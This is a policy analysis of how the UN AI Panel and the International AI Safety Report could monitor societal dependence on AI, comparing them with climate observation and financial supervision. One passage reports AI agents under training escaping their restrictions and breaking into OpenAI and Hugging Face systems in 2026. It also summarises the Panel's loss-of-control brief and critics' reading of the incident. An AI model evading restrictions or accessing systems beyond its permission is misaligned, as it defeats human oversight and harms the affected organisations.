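Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the definition of AI in the Panel's report and traces how official definitions have changed. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that people design to operate with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both references in 2023, and the EU AI Act restored the reference to design in 2024. The Panel's 2026 definition has neither, and describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and learn from experience.

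Salvaggio argues that this wording makes AI seem to come from nowhere. If governments adopt the definition, their policies may overlook the people who decide what a system is for. He connects the definition to Bengio's warnings about AI that acts in ways its designers don't anticipate, and argues that focusing on what systems can do draws attention away from who built them to do it.

The preliminary report partly answers Salvaggio's criticism, as he acknowledges, because it identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. Ten days before his article appeared, the presenter for the Panel's working group on human rights told the Dialogue that AI persuasion and manipulation are "engineered" and therefore governable. Bengio said in the same session that concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests largely determine the direction of AI. A panel that wanted to hide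 human responsibility would be unlikely to have said this in front of ministers. The link to Bengio is also weaker because the OECD had removed the reference to humans from its definition three years earlier.

Salvaggio has still identified a gap that matters for dependence. Someone who started from the Panel's definition would tend to count systems and their abilities, and might never ask who controls them or on what terms. Dobbe similarly complained that the Safety Report left out the user. A monitor would need to include both the supplier and the user.

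### What governments asked of the Panel

Several governments have already raised the issue of dependence. At the June briefing, Bangladesh asked how countries that use AI more than they develop it could prevent their dependency on large technology companies "from being leveraged against" them. Britain encouraged the Panel to study how AI spreads and how critical sectors adopt it. Latvia mentioned the loss of cognitive skills through overreliance, and Russia mentioned the concentration of infrastructure in a few states. The co-chairs had dozens of questions to answer in a short time and didn't get to Bangladesh's.

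Other requests varied. The Group of 77 (a large bloc of developing countries) and China jointly asked for concrete recommendations, which the Panel may not give. India wanted equal attention to AI's opportunities. France urged the members not to be afraid to sound the alarm. With 40 part-time experts, the Panel can meet only some of these requests.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The meeting produced few requests for the Panel. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, observed four areas of convergence, and none includes a request for the Panel to measure anything. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them as AI's promise and its wider implications, the divides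 between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

In his opening speech, Guterres asked scientists in general to "keep bringing evidence into the light". He also promoted an initiative that asks every major AI company to measure and disclose its carbon, water and land use. A few companies had taken first steps. The UN could also ask companies for figures on dependence, such as the number of hospitals, banks and public offices that rely on each model, but companies would be free to ignore that request too.

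The next opportunity to change the Panel's tasks is approaching. The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 and will have the Panel's next annual report to consider. The Assembly's president appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its co-chairs in October 2026, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The resolution requires the co-chairs to consult governments on priorities for AI governance and to pass the results to the review that begins later in 2027.

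A government that wanted the Panel to track dependence could therefore propose it to those two ambassadors. It could suggest adding a single sentence to the new terms to request a fixed set of figures in every annual report. Obtaining the figures would be harder, because a General Assembly resolution can't compel a company to hand over its customer list. National governments can compel companies by law, so the proposal would be more convincing if its sponsors promised to collect the data at home and share them.

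## Keeping an assessment current

Figures on dependence would start going out of date as soon as governments collected them. The faster dependence changes, the more this matters, but neither body has measured how fast it changes. The pace of change in AI itself is much better documented, and both bodies have struggled to keep up with it.

### The publication calendar

The table lists the two bodies' main publications and, where there was one, the international meeting that each preceded.

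| Date | Publication | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Safety Report, interim edition | AI summit, Seoul |
| January 2025 | Safety Report, first full edition | AI summit, Paris |
| October 2025 | First key update: AI capabilities and risks | – |
| November 2025 | Second key update: safeguards and risk management | – |
| 3 February 2026 | Safety Report, second full edition | AI summit, India |
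| 1 July 2026 | UN Panel, preliminary report | Global Dialogue, Geneva |
| 21 September 2026 | UN Panel, first thematic brief: AI agents | General Assembly's High-Level Week, New York |
| November 2026 | UN Panel, second thematic brief: AI capacity | AI safety summit, Bridgetown |
| 2027 | UN Panel, first comprehensive report | Global Dialogue, New York (May) |

Most of these dates follow the diplomatic calendar. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) presents the February edition as a basis for discussion at the Indian summit later that month. This timing suits an assessment, since ministers are most likely to read a report just before they meet to discuss its subject. A monitor should instead choose dates that fit what it measures. It should announce them in advance, as statistics offices do with unemployment figures, so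 that nobody can suspect it of holding back bad news until a summit is over.

The Safety Report covers evidence published up to about two months before its release. The team finished writing the 2025 edition on 5 December 2024. Before it appeared in January, OpenAI announced much better test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about them. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025.

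The UN Panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to Oweke, and published its preliminary report only four months later. The report's chart of AI test scores runs to April or May 2026 (its two headings give different months), but its computing data end in early 2025. Data in the same report can therefore differ in age by more than a year.

### How old the evidence gets

Suppose an annual report includes evidence up to two months before publication. Its newest evidence is two months old when the report comes out and 14 months old just before the next edition. If a minister opens the report on a random day, its newest evidence will be 8 months old on average.

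The United Nations report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The table shows how much an ability improving at that rate would have grown since the cut-off.

| | Age of newest evidence | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| On publication | 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
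| On average | 8 months | 2.2 times | 4 times |
| Just before the next edition | 14 months | 4 times | 11 times |

In the last row, 14 months is two doublings at the slower rate and three and a half at the faster one, so the ability has grown between fourfold and elevenfold since the experts last reviewed the evidence. In early December 2026, the latest Safety Report is close to this 14-month case because its newest evidence is a year old. Most of the studies it cites are older and describe even earlier events.

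### Key updates

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) of the Safety Report's team, explains that a single annual report is too slow and announces the first key update, a shorter publication between editions.

They had large gains in AI capabilities to report. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25% since the start of the year. Between January and August, the length of software task that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from 40 minutes to over two hours. It had at least tripled in seven months, doubling about every four and a half months, near the fast end of the range in the table.

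A month later, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how developers, researchers and governments were managing AI's risks.

The updates helped less than they could have, because they appeared nine and ten months after the main report and covered different subjects. If the first one also had a two-month delay, it cut the maximum age of the evidence on capabilities from 14 months to 11. Two updates on the same subjects, at four and eight months, would have cut it to six. Neither update was about dependence. In the second, Bengio and colleagues left discussion of society's ability to absorb and recover from harm for the 2026 edition.

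More frequent publication also requires more care with definitions. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the length of tasks that AI systems could complete at about half an hour, down from a reported figure of over two hours in October 2025, although AI hadn't got worse. The October figure was for tasks that the systems completed half the time, and the February one was for tasks they completed reliably. The two bodies also give different starting points for FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. Bengio and colleagues put the top score in early 2025 at about 10%, while the United Nations report gives 19% for January of that year.

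The counts of AI users have the same problem. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and in July the United Nations report put weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion. These figures suggest growth of more than 40% in five months, but the February report's introduction also says that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, and by that measure the number barely changed. The 700 million may cover ChatGPT alone, since it matches the total implied by the same report's estimates about ChatGPT's users. If so, the February and July figures cover different groups of products, and the difference between them doesn't measure growth.

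### Why dependence may change more slowly

Dependence comes at the end of a long process. The UN Panel's report distinguishes between the technology, access to it, its adoption by organisations, and its spread across the economy. Adoption can be slow because of high initial costs, uncertain returns and resistance to change. A model that could run a hospital's records in March may not be in use there until the following year, after managers have found the money and trained the staff. The hospital could still go back at that point, because its clerks remember the old procedure. It may take several more years for those clerks to retire and for the hospital to lose that option.

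Bengio and colleagues point out that people need time to fit AI into their work, and that researchers then need time to collect and analyse data on the effects. An annual report could therefore be frequent enough to track some forms of dependence, even though it is too infrequent to keep up with AI's capabilities.

Other forms of dependence can appear much faster. If one company supplies records software to half the hospitals in a country, it can add an AI model in a single update, and all those hospitals will be using the same model by the next morning. Most could probably do without it at first, but they share a supplier from the first day, and a yearly survey might not record that for many months.

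As AI models improve, organisations may depend on them more. A hospital that used AI only to draft letters may let it assign shifts, and later book operating theatres. A jump in AI capability is therefore an early sign that dependence may grow, though it doesn't show where or how soon. A monitor of dependence could use the existing assessments to track capability and focus its own work on measuring what organisations can still do without AI.

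### Choosing an interval

How often to measure something depends on how fast it changes, how much change a government can afford to miss, and how long the figures take to appear:

*longest interval = change one can afford to miss ÷ speed of change − delay before publication*

The table applies this with a two-month delay. The speeds in the first two rows are invented, and the last row uses the doubling times from the United Nations report.

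| What is measured | Speed | Change one can afford to miss | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who can work without AI | Falls 3 points a year | 6 points | 22 months |
| Hospitals that use the most common model | Rises 2 points a month | 10 points | 3 months |
| Length of task that AI can complete | Doubles every 4–7 months | One doubling | 2–5 months |

An annual report is fast enough for the first row but much too slow for the other two. Outages happen too fast for any survey to track, so monitoring them requires automatic alerts from providers.

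Researchers can measure how fast dependence on AI is changing, but how large a change they can safely miss depends on how much a government can still reverse. If a health service could retrain six in every hundred staff within a year, it can wait until the share who can work without AI has fallen by six points, but if it could retrain only two, it needs to know sooner.

Shortening the delay can matter as much as measuring more often. With a five-month delay in the second row, the figures would be too old by the time they were published, however often the survey was repeated. Many studies of AI's effects have longer delays than that. The Danish records described earlier stop in December 2024, but the study appeared in 2026.

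Nobody knows how fast dependence on AI is changing before measuring it at least twice. A new monitor would do best to start with short intervals between measurements and lengthen them if little changes. Starting with long intervals is riskier, because the need for shorter ones may become clear only after the change has happened.

### The first thematic brief

When it launched its preliminary report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described itself as "a scientific body designed to move with the technology". Security breaches tested this claim almost at once. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating got around their restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

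The Panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September, less than three months after it ended. That is very fast for a scientific assessment. Without thematic briefs, governments would have had to wait until 2027 for the Panel's view.

The brief also updated an important judgement. In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control in which nobody has a clear way to regain it. In the press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could lead to a loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had come together in a real system that summer. People stopped the agents, so the incident doesn't refute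 the February judgement, but a government that had only the February report would have missed a serious warning.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could publish its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, quickly because others had already done the investigating. The UN's page for the brief lists disclosures by both companies and an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A brief on whether hospitals could cope without AI would have had no comparable material.

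A good subject for a brief arose the same summer, when the US export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models for 18 days. This was a rare chance to find out which customers could carry on without those models. Neither of the Panel's briefs so far is about the episode, perhaps because the Panel had other priorities, or perhaps because nobody had collected the facts.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns in its brief that a failure at one company can affect others, including in other countries, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. This also applies to dependence on AI. A hospital that loses its records system for an afternoon can't tell whether hundreds of others have the same problem.

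### How the Panel chooses its subjects

The founding resolution lets the Panel choose its subjects, and the preliminary report says only that briefs will address "developments as they arise". So far, the news and the diplomatic calendar seem to have strongly influenced its choices. The first brief followed a widely reported incident and came out as world leaders gathered in New York. The second came out just before a summit in Barbados.

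That second brief, on how countries can build the capacity to benefit from AI, is the closest yet to the subject of dependence. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), which reported its release on 22 November, says the Panel argues that a country doesn't need to develop frontier models. It can use existing systems, build narrower models for particular tasks, or adapt models that anyone can download. The Panel adds that countries can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data.

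Downloaded models would make countries less reliant on foreign developers, but not on the foreign owners of any computers they rent. The Panel's members also observe in the United Nations report that developers can't see how people use a model after downloading it. A country's switch to such models would therefore make it harder for outsiders to tell what would stop if the models failed.

*Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN Innovation Network (UNIN), dates the brief to 20 November and says that figures for computing power, models and training are incomplete, because countries also need expertise, relevant data and effective institutions. This is a good reason not to rely on supply figures to measure dependence. But neither UNIN nor Xinhua mentions any measure of what a country would lose if a supplier withdrew, and a country could score well on capacity and still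 be unable to run its hospitals for a week without a foreign model.

The Panel lists financial markets as a subject for briefs. A brief on them could be the first to deal directly with systemic dependence, since many banks may rely on similar models.

### The costs of speed

Two weeks after the September brief was published, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) questioned in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* why the Panel had chosen this incident out of all those available. In their view, the choice presumes that agents pose a new kind of problem, when the incident was a familiar failure of secure design and corporate oversight. They argue that the system did what its developers had built it to do when it took a harmful shortcut, because it had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and only weak rules. Treating this as a fault in the model, they argue,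 shifts attention away from the company, whose legal liability would be reason enough to act.

In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges this explanation by calling neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, although it considers the agents' goals a graver concern. The two explanations are compatible, because a company can be careless with a system that has learned to break rules. More time probably wouldn't have ended the disagreement, but it might have let the Panel explain both views in more detail.

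Another of the criticisms is more clearly about haste. The brief has a disclaimer that words such as "goal" and "cheat" don't imply a humanlike mind. Tucker and colleagues found later passages that seem to forget this, including one in which agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of their group. A careful editor might have caught that, but the Panel had published an "advance unedited version". (The press release has a smaller sign of haste, a quotation that contains the same sentence twice.)

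Faster publications also tend to have fewer reviewers. The second key update had 13 writers and lists three outside people who gave comments. The full edition, published about two months later, had more than 30 writers and lists 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations among its reviewers. The same kind of international advisory panel commented on both. Still, a mistake about hospitals is more likely to go uncorrected if nobody who works with hospitals has read the draft.

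The main drawback of briefs for monitoring dependence may be that they draw attention away from it. Forty part-time experts can write only a few a year, and a sudden incident will usually seem more urgent than a gradual change. The slow loss of a skill is never the main news of the week, as a break-in can be, so a panel that chooses subjects as they arise may keep putting it off. It could avoid this by reserving one brief a year for slow changes, whatever else happens.

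Figures that are published repeatedly can be released quickly with less loss of care, because their definition is fixed and each new release only needs checking for errors. Statistics offices often publish an early estimate and correct it later. The Panel already does something similar with the September brief, promising on its page to post updated versions at the same link and list the earlier ones. It could do the same with a figure for how many hospitals can work without AI, publishing a first estimate within weeks and correcting it as more hospitals report.

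## Linking assessment to observation: climate science and finance

Someone would have to collect those reports from hospitals. Climate scientists who write assessments don't have this problem, because weather services, space agencies and research institutes take and publish the measurements. Financial regulators are trying to build a similar system for measuring banks' use of AI, but they started much later and with far less data.

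### The IPCC is not a monitor

The IPCC is the usual model for an international panel on AI, but it does not monitor the climate. According to a 2008 copy of its mandate page, it does no research, "nor does it monitor climate related data or parameters". It has hundreds of authors, thousands of reviewers and 195 member governments, whose representatives make the major decisions (IPCC, 2024).

Those governments are involved from start to finish. According to the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures*, they agree on a report's scope, outline, schedule and budget before writing begins. After the reviews, they meet and go through the summary for policymakers line by line, but accept the much longer report it summarizes without discussing its wording. In a statement on its procedures, the IPCC (2010) calls it remarkable that "every participating government has approved every word" of a summary.

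Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a minister to dismiss a finding that the ministry's own delegate accepted. But it would be a very bad way to publish an indicator. If 195 governments had to agree on the wording of each month's unemployment figures, the figures would be late, and the worst ones might never be published.

Even the IPCC's timetable is now in dispute. Its last volume on the physical science appeared in 2021, and its current cycle began in July 2023. Governments failed at six meetings in a row to agree when to publish the next three volumes, most recently in Addis Ababa in October 2026. On 4 December they settled the 2027 budget but left the timetable open, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports.

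*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that remained after the Addis Ababa meeting. Under all of them, the physical science volume would come out in April or May 2028 and the last volume between September 2028 and July 2029. Governments mainly disagree over whether all three volumes should come out in 2028, in time for the Paris Agreement's next review of global progress. Some think that this would rush the authors and politicise the science. Under every option, only the physical science volume would be ready before the review's technical phase ends in June 2028.

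### Who measures the climate

Around seven years will therefore pass between two assessments of the physical science. Measurement continues regardless, because it doesn't depend on the IPCC.

The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS), an international programme, maintains the list of essential climate variables to measure. GCOS's *About Essential Climate Variables* gives the current total as 55. Each variable must be critical for describing the climate and how it is changing, and technically feasible to observe worldwide, and its data must be affordable to produce and store. GCOS's *Call for Review of Essential Climate Variable* adds that experts also specify how finely to measure each variable in space and time, how soon the data must be available, and how much uncertainty is acceptable. "Dependence on AI" is only a topic, and would not qualify as a variable under these much more demanding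 requirements until someone had settled who should answer which question, how often, and with what margin of error.

GCOS also has principles for keeping measurements comparable over decades. When a new instrument replaces an old one, the two should run side by side for long enough to show how their readings differ. Operators should record where each instrument is, how it works and what has changed around it. Stations with long unbroken records should stay open for as long as possible, and the data should be openly available. None of this is binding, and coverage is still patchy. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that only 13.4% of the world's land meets the standard for monitoring annual rain and snowfall.

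Annual reports put the measurements in a form governments can use. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) publishes one, the *State of the Global Climate*, with national weather services and research institutes. Its scope note describes it as an update of key indicators that complements the IPCC's work. Forster and colleagues recalculate the IPCC's figures every year, including how much of the warming is caused by people. Their fourth update appeared in June 2026 and covers the period to the end of 2025. They draw on more than 40 global datasets and avoid fundamentally new methods so that, as far as possible, changes in the figures reflect changes in the climate.

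### One indicator, from the ocean to the IPCC

The Earth's energy imbalance shows how this works. It is the difference between the energy the planet absorbs from the sun and the energy it sends back into space. When the imbalance is positive, the planet is gaining heat.

About 91% of that heat goes into the ocean, so the measurement starts with thermometers in the water, many of them on drifting floats. Research groups use these scattered readings to estimate how much heat the whole ocean holds, and Forster and colleagues use the same five datasets as the IPCC did. They then add the heat that has warmed the land and air and melted ice. The figures for land, air and ice stop in 2020, so for later years they assume the ocean's share is still 91% and scale up the ocean figure to get the total. The imbalance is the rate at which the total grows, expressed in watts per square metre of the Earth's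 surface.

Satellites provide a check on the ocean data by measuring the radiation that enters and leaves the atmosphere. The check is only partly independent, because scientists use an estimate of ocean heat to set the overall level of the satellite record. Both show the energy imbalance growing since 2001, by 0.30 watts per square metre per decade in the ocean data and 0.44 in the satellite record.

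In 2021 the IPCC estimated Earth's energy imbalance at 0.79 watts per square metre for 2006–2018. The new update gives 1.12 for 2013–2025, which Forster and colleagues describe as a 40% increase. However, they also recalculated the earlier period with the latest data and got 0.87. Measured from that figure, the increase is 0.25 watts per square metre, or about 29%, so roughly a quarter of the reported rise comes from better data about the earlier period. Readers can work out this breakdown because the update gives all three figures together. The uncertainty ranges for the two periods also overlap. The scientists now drafting the next IPCC report can also use the update, whatever publication date governments choose.

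This system is fragile. Operators are gradually retiring the satellites that measure the Earth's radiation, and much of the ocean work relies on short-term project funding. In February 2026, GCOS panels and invited experts met in Harwell, England, to assess how secure the measurements of each variable were. They asked, among other things, whether a single point of failure could end them. They found many parts of the system under considerable threat, including those that measure the energy imbalance. Anyone building a monitor of AI dependence should also ask whether a single point of failure could end it, especially if its data come from two or three companies.

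### How financial authorities monitor AI

Finance has no equivalent of the IPCC, but its supervisors can question banks and insurers and require them to change what they do. The Financial Stability Board coordinates these national authorities internationally. South Africa, then president of the G20 group of large economies, asked the Board how these authorities could monitor AI. The Board responded with *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025).

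For dependence on suppliers, it proposes about twenty indicators in five groups. The table gives examples.

| What authorities want to know | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| How much AI comes from outside | Share of AI applications that outside suppliers provide; share that run on computers elsewhere |
| Which services are critical | Registers of critical AI services and their suppliers |
| How concentrated supply is | Number of critical services that rely on one supplier or on closely connected ones; exposure to AI services from particular countries |
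| How easily firms could switch | Cost of switching and time needed; number of competing suppliers |
| How much is at stake for the system | Share of the sector's assets held by firms whose critical operations rely on outside AI |

These indicators come much closer to measuring systemic dependence than anything in the Safety Report or the UN Panel's report. The time needed to switch is the substitution time that was missing from the outage calculation, and the last row gives more weight to the institutions that matter most. But none of them shows whether a bank's staff could still do the work themselves.

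The board also acknowledges that authorities collect little of this today. Its survey in early 2025 drew 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority gathered some data on AI adoption, mostly by surveying firms, and most of that reporting was voluntary. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often. Of the supervisors that had data, just over half published totals.

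The largest gaps concern dependence. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service. Few authorities assessed how critical each service was, and those that did tended to rely on the firms' own judgement. The surveys generally left out the AI suppliers, many of which no financial regulator supervises. Banks also classify models inconsistently. Some report a bought model that they have modified as the supplier's, while others report it as their own, so the same system can count as a dependence at one bank and not at another.

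Authorities know even less about whether similar AI models make banks and traders act alike. The board writes that no direct measure is available yet, and suggests counting the institutions that use each popular model. It also cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in stock trading, including its volume. Studying outages is useful because it doesn't rely on people disclosing that they use the tool. But it can't show which firms were affected, or whether they could have managed without ChatGPT for longer.

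Britain has the best published figures. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms in 2022 and again in 2024. Between the surveys, the share of AI uses implemented by outside suppliers rose from 17% to 33%, and the three most common model suppliers went from 18% to 44% of all those named. The latter figures count mentions rather than the amount of work, so a supplier of one minor tool counts as much as one that runs a bank's payments. Still, they provide a repeated measure of concentration among customers, and they suggest that customers can converge on a few suppliers even while, as the OECD found, the number of competitive developers grows.

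The firms rated only about 16% of the uses implemented by outsiders as highly material. That is reassuring about 2024, but it is weak evidence about late 2026. Two years between surveys is too long for a sector adopting AI quickly.

### Britain's rules for critical suppliers

British regulators have also tried to oversee the suppliers directly. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes two relevant sets of rules.

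One set of rules requires financial firms to identify their important services, decide how much disruption to each they could tolerate, and show that they can stay within those limits in severe but plausible conditions. The rules cover AI like any other technology and have applied in full since 2025. Their numerical limits make the vague question of whether a bank could cope more precise.

The other set applies to suppliers. A 2023 law lets the British finance ministry designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators published detailed rules in November 2024. In July 2026, Shelby still described the designation of large AI and cloud companies as something commentators expected.

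The Bank of England's statements have moved in the same direction. In April 2025 its Financial Policy Committee identified reliance on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible systemic risk, and an AI consortium that the Bank set up that year also discussed it. In May 2026 the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority and the finance ministry warned in a joint statement that the most advanced AI models were already better than a skilled human at carrying out cyberattacks. They called on firms to improve their oversight of suppliers and their ability to recover. The statement added no new rules and, like the Safety Report's section on resilience, was mainly about attackers.

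Shelby argues that trustworthy AI and resilient services are different things. A bank may use an accurate, fair and well-documented model and still be unable to operate without it. The paper sorts each use of AI by how critical it is and what would happen if it failed. The bank might be able to switch to another model or fall back on a slower method, such as manual work, or it might have no alternative.

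In one of the paper's examples, a bank uses an AI assistant to answer customers but keeps a call centre large enough to take over. This is manageable, but if the bank then shrinks the call centre to save money, it loses its fallback even though the AI hasn't changed. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" when the manual process has been shut down or the staff no longer know how to run it. The hospital with a paper procedure that nobody can carry out also has a fictional fallback.

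The paper also points out that AI can fail without stopping. A model that approves loans may answer every application on time while its decisions get steadily worse, perhaps because the lender's customers have changed or the supplier has updated the model. A rule that measures disruption only in hours of downtime would miss this. Firms should therefore decide in advance how inaccurate a model can become before they count it as having failed.

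This advice is useful, but the framework contains no data and its examples are invented. Shelby acknowledges that the categories are qualitative and that a firm will struggle to detect gradual errors in a model it can reach only through a supplier's interface. The framework also leaves it to the authorities to look across firms.

### The three systems compared

The table sets climate observation, financial monitoring of AI and the two AI assessments against the five requirements for a monitor.

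| Requirement | Climate observation | Financial monitoring of AI | Safety Report and UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed indicators | 55 variables with agreed technical standards | A proposed list; definitions differ between authorities and firms | None for dependence |
| Access to data | Mostly public instruments and shared data; funding is insecure | Supervisors can question firms but often rely on voluntary answers; most AI suppliers are out of reach | Published research and whatever companies volunteer |
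| Short enough interval | Yearly for the main indicators | Yearly at best | Yearly, with shorter publications in between |
| View across sectors and countries | Worldwide, with gaps | One sector; comparisons between countries are difficult | All sectors and many countries, where studies exist |
| Recipient who can act | Governments in general | National supervisors with power over firms | Governments in general |

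Climate observation is strongest on the first two rows of the table and no better than the AI assessments on the last. Its measurements are excellent, but they have not forced any government to act. Finance has weaker data, but a supervisor who learns that a bank can't process payments without one supplier can order the bank to fix the problem. For slow-moving dependence in hospitals or schools, copying financial supervision may be more valuable than copying climate observation.

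### Where the comparison with climate fails

A degree of warming means the same thing everywhere, whereas "uses AI" can mean that one clerk drafts emails with a chatbot or that a model assigns every shift. Scientists can measure the ocean's temperature themselves, but most data on AI use are private. The Financial Stability Board notes that banks hesitate to share details even at industry round tables.

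People, unlike the ocean, also respond to being measured. If regulators set a limit on the share of critical services that rely on one supplier, some banks will reduce their reliance and others will reclassify services as non-critical.

AI also changes faster than a system like GCOS can revise its list of variables. According to GCOS's *ECV Rationalization*, work on a new set began in 2024, but the set will take effect only with the next implementation plan, in 2028. That pace is reasonable for sea temperature. But a list of AI indicators drawn up in 2024 might have counted people who used chatbots, and by 2028 it would provide little information about agents that carry out whole tasks with almost no human supervision.

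A monitor can reduce this problem in two ways. First, its indicators can describe the work rather than the technology. For example, it makes sense to ask whether a hospital could run safely for three days without its AI, whether that AI is a chatbot, an agent or something newer. Second, when a definition has to change, the monitor can apply the rule about overlapping instruments by asking both the old and the new question for a few rounds.

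AI assessments can't recalculate the past as easily as climate science can. Forster and colleagues could revise the figure for 2006–2018 because the original temperature readings still exist. If nobody tests a hospital's clerks in 2027, no later method will reveal what they could do that year.

But climate science has its own disputes about definitions, and they are most serious when measuring human activity. Following the IPCC's approach, Forster and colleagues put the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2023 at 56.3 billion tonnes. National inventories add up to only 45.7 billion, almost a fifth less. The main reason is that governments count extra forest growth on land they manage as reducing their emissions, while the IPCC's approach treats much of that growth as natural.

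These inventories are a better comparison for AI dependence than the thermometer. Governments compile them from information about their own economies, have an interest in the result, and need common rules. An IPCC task force sets those rules in methodology reports. This is a useful precedent for the UN Panel, which could publish a method for measuring dependence and leave governments to apply it. However, the IPCC's members gave it the task of developing methods, and the UN resolution contains no similar task.

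Scientists can also check national emissions inventories by estimating emissions from the gases they measure in the air, and such studies have found that the inventories tend to be too low. AI has no such check, and the nearest equivalent is an outage or a drill, which shows whether an organisation's reported fallback works.

### Proposals for an AI panel or observatory

Most early calls for an "IPCC for AI" asked for assessment. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued in the *Financial Times* for an expert body to inform governments about AI's capabilities and risks. The UN's advisory body had a similar aim when it proposed the UN Panel a year later.

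Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and colleagues proposed combining assessment and observation in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory* (2023). They took inspiration from the IPCC but thought an AI body would have to work much faster. Their observatory would assess AI in an annual report and observe it through a database of incidents and a register of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects. The Financial Stability Board's plan covers only observation, in a single sector.

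Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, doubted that one institution could do everything. They favoured a broad report under the UN and a separate, independent one on the risks of advanced AI. Two reports roughly like these now exist, and both are assessments.

Oweke points out that the IPCC's long cycles leave time for extensive review, so the finished reports stand up to scrutiny. This is a good argument against rushing an assessment, but a weaker one against measuring frequently. The annual climate indicators are quick to produce largely because the IPCC had already spent years examining their methods.

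Of these proposals, the register in Mulgan and colleagues' observatory would be the most useful for monitoring dependence, because it could show which important services run on the same model. It would still need data, which national supervisors could start collecting from the firms they already oversee. They could ask each firm for its critical AI services and the suppliers behind them, then send the totals to the shared register. Banks would come first, since their supervisors already have the power to collect this information and a draft list of questions, while in many countries no supervisor has ever asked hospitals for it.

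## Testing the substitute: existing data and three cases

A register like this could build on existing data. AI developers and statistics offices already publish figures on AI use, some every two weeks, and records of outages appear within hours. If these data covered the right things, governments might not need a new monitor, or a frequently updated assessment might be enough. Three cases test this: a government order that cut off two AI models, an outage at an internet company, and a gradual loss of skill among software engineers.

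### What others already measure

Developers have the most detailed data. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts samples of conversations with its model Claude by the kind of work involved, and OpenAI has published a large study of how people use ChatGPT. Statistics offices survey users instead, as the US Census Bureau does in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, does in a survey of how businesses use technology.

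Failures are recorded separately. The OECD searches news reports for incidents in which AI caused or could have caused harm. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) classifies the entries in the public AI Incident Database. Providers, including internet companies such as Cloudflare, report outages on their status pages.

| Series | Interval | Coverage | Example figure | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
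| Anthropic's Economic Index | Every few months | Samples of Claude conversations | 77% of use through the API was automation (September 2025) | Other developers' models |
| OpenAI's usage study | Occasional | Consumer ChatGPT accounts | Over 70% of messages weren't about work (mid-2025) | Business accounts |
| US Census Bureau survey | Two weeks | Sample of 1.2 million businesses | About 10% used AI (September 2025) | What would stop without AI |
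| Eurostat survey | One year | EU businesses with at least 10 employees | 20% used AI (2025) | Hospitals, schools, banks and public offices |
| OECD and MIT incident collections | Continuous | Publicly reported incidents | 233 new incidents in the database MIT uses (2024) | Anything nobody reports |
| Status pages | Minutes to hours | The provider's own services | Nearly six hours of disruption at Cloudflare (November 2025) | What customers couldn't do |

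Several of these series are updated often enough for a monitor, but none regularly measures whether an organisation could do its work without AI. The series are also hard to combine. In the table, the rate of AI use among European businesses is twice the American rate, but the two are not directly comparable. Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms, which use AI less, and the Census Bureau was asking only about use in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks.

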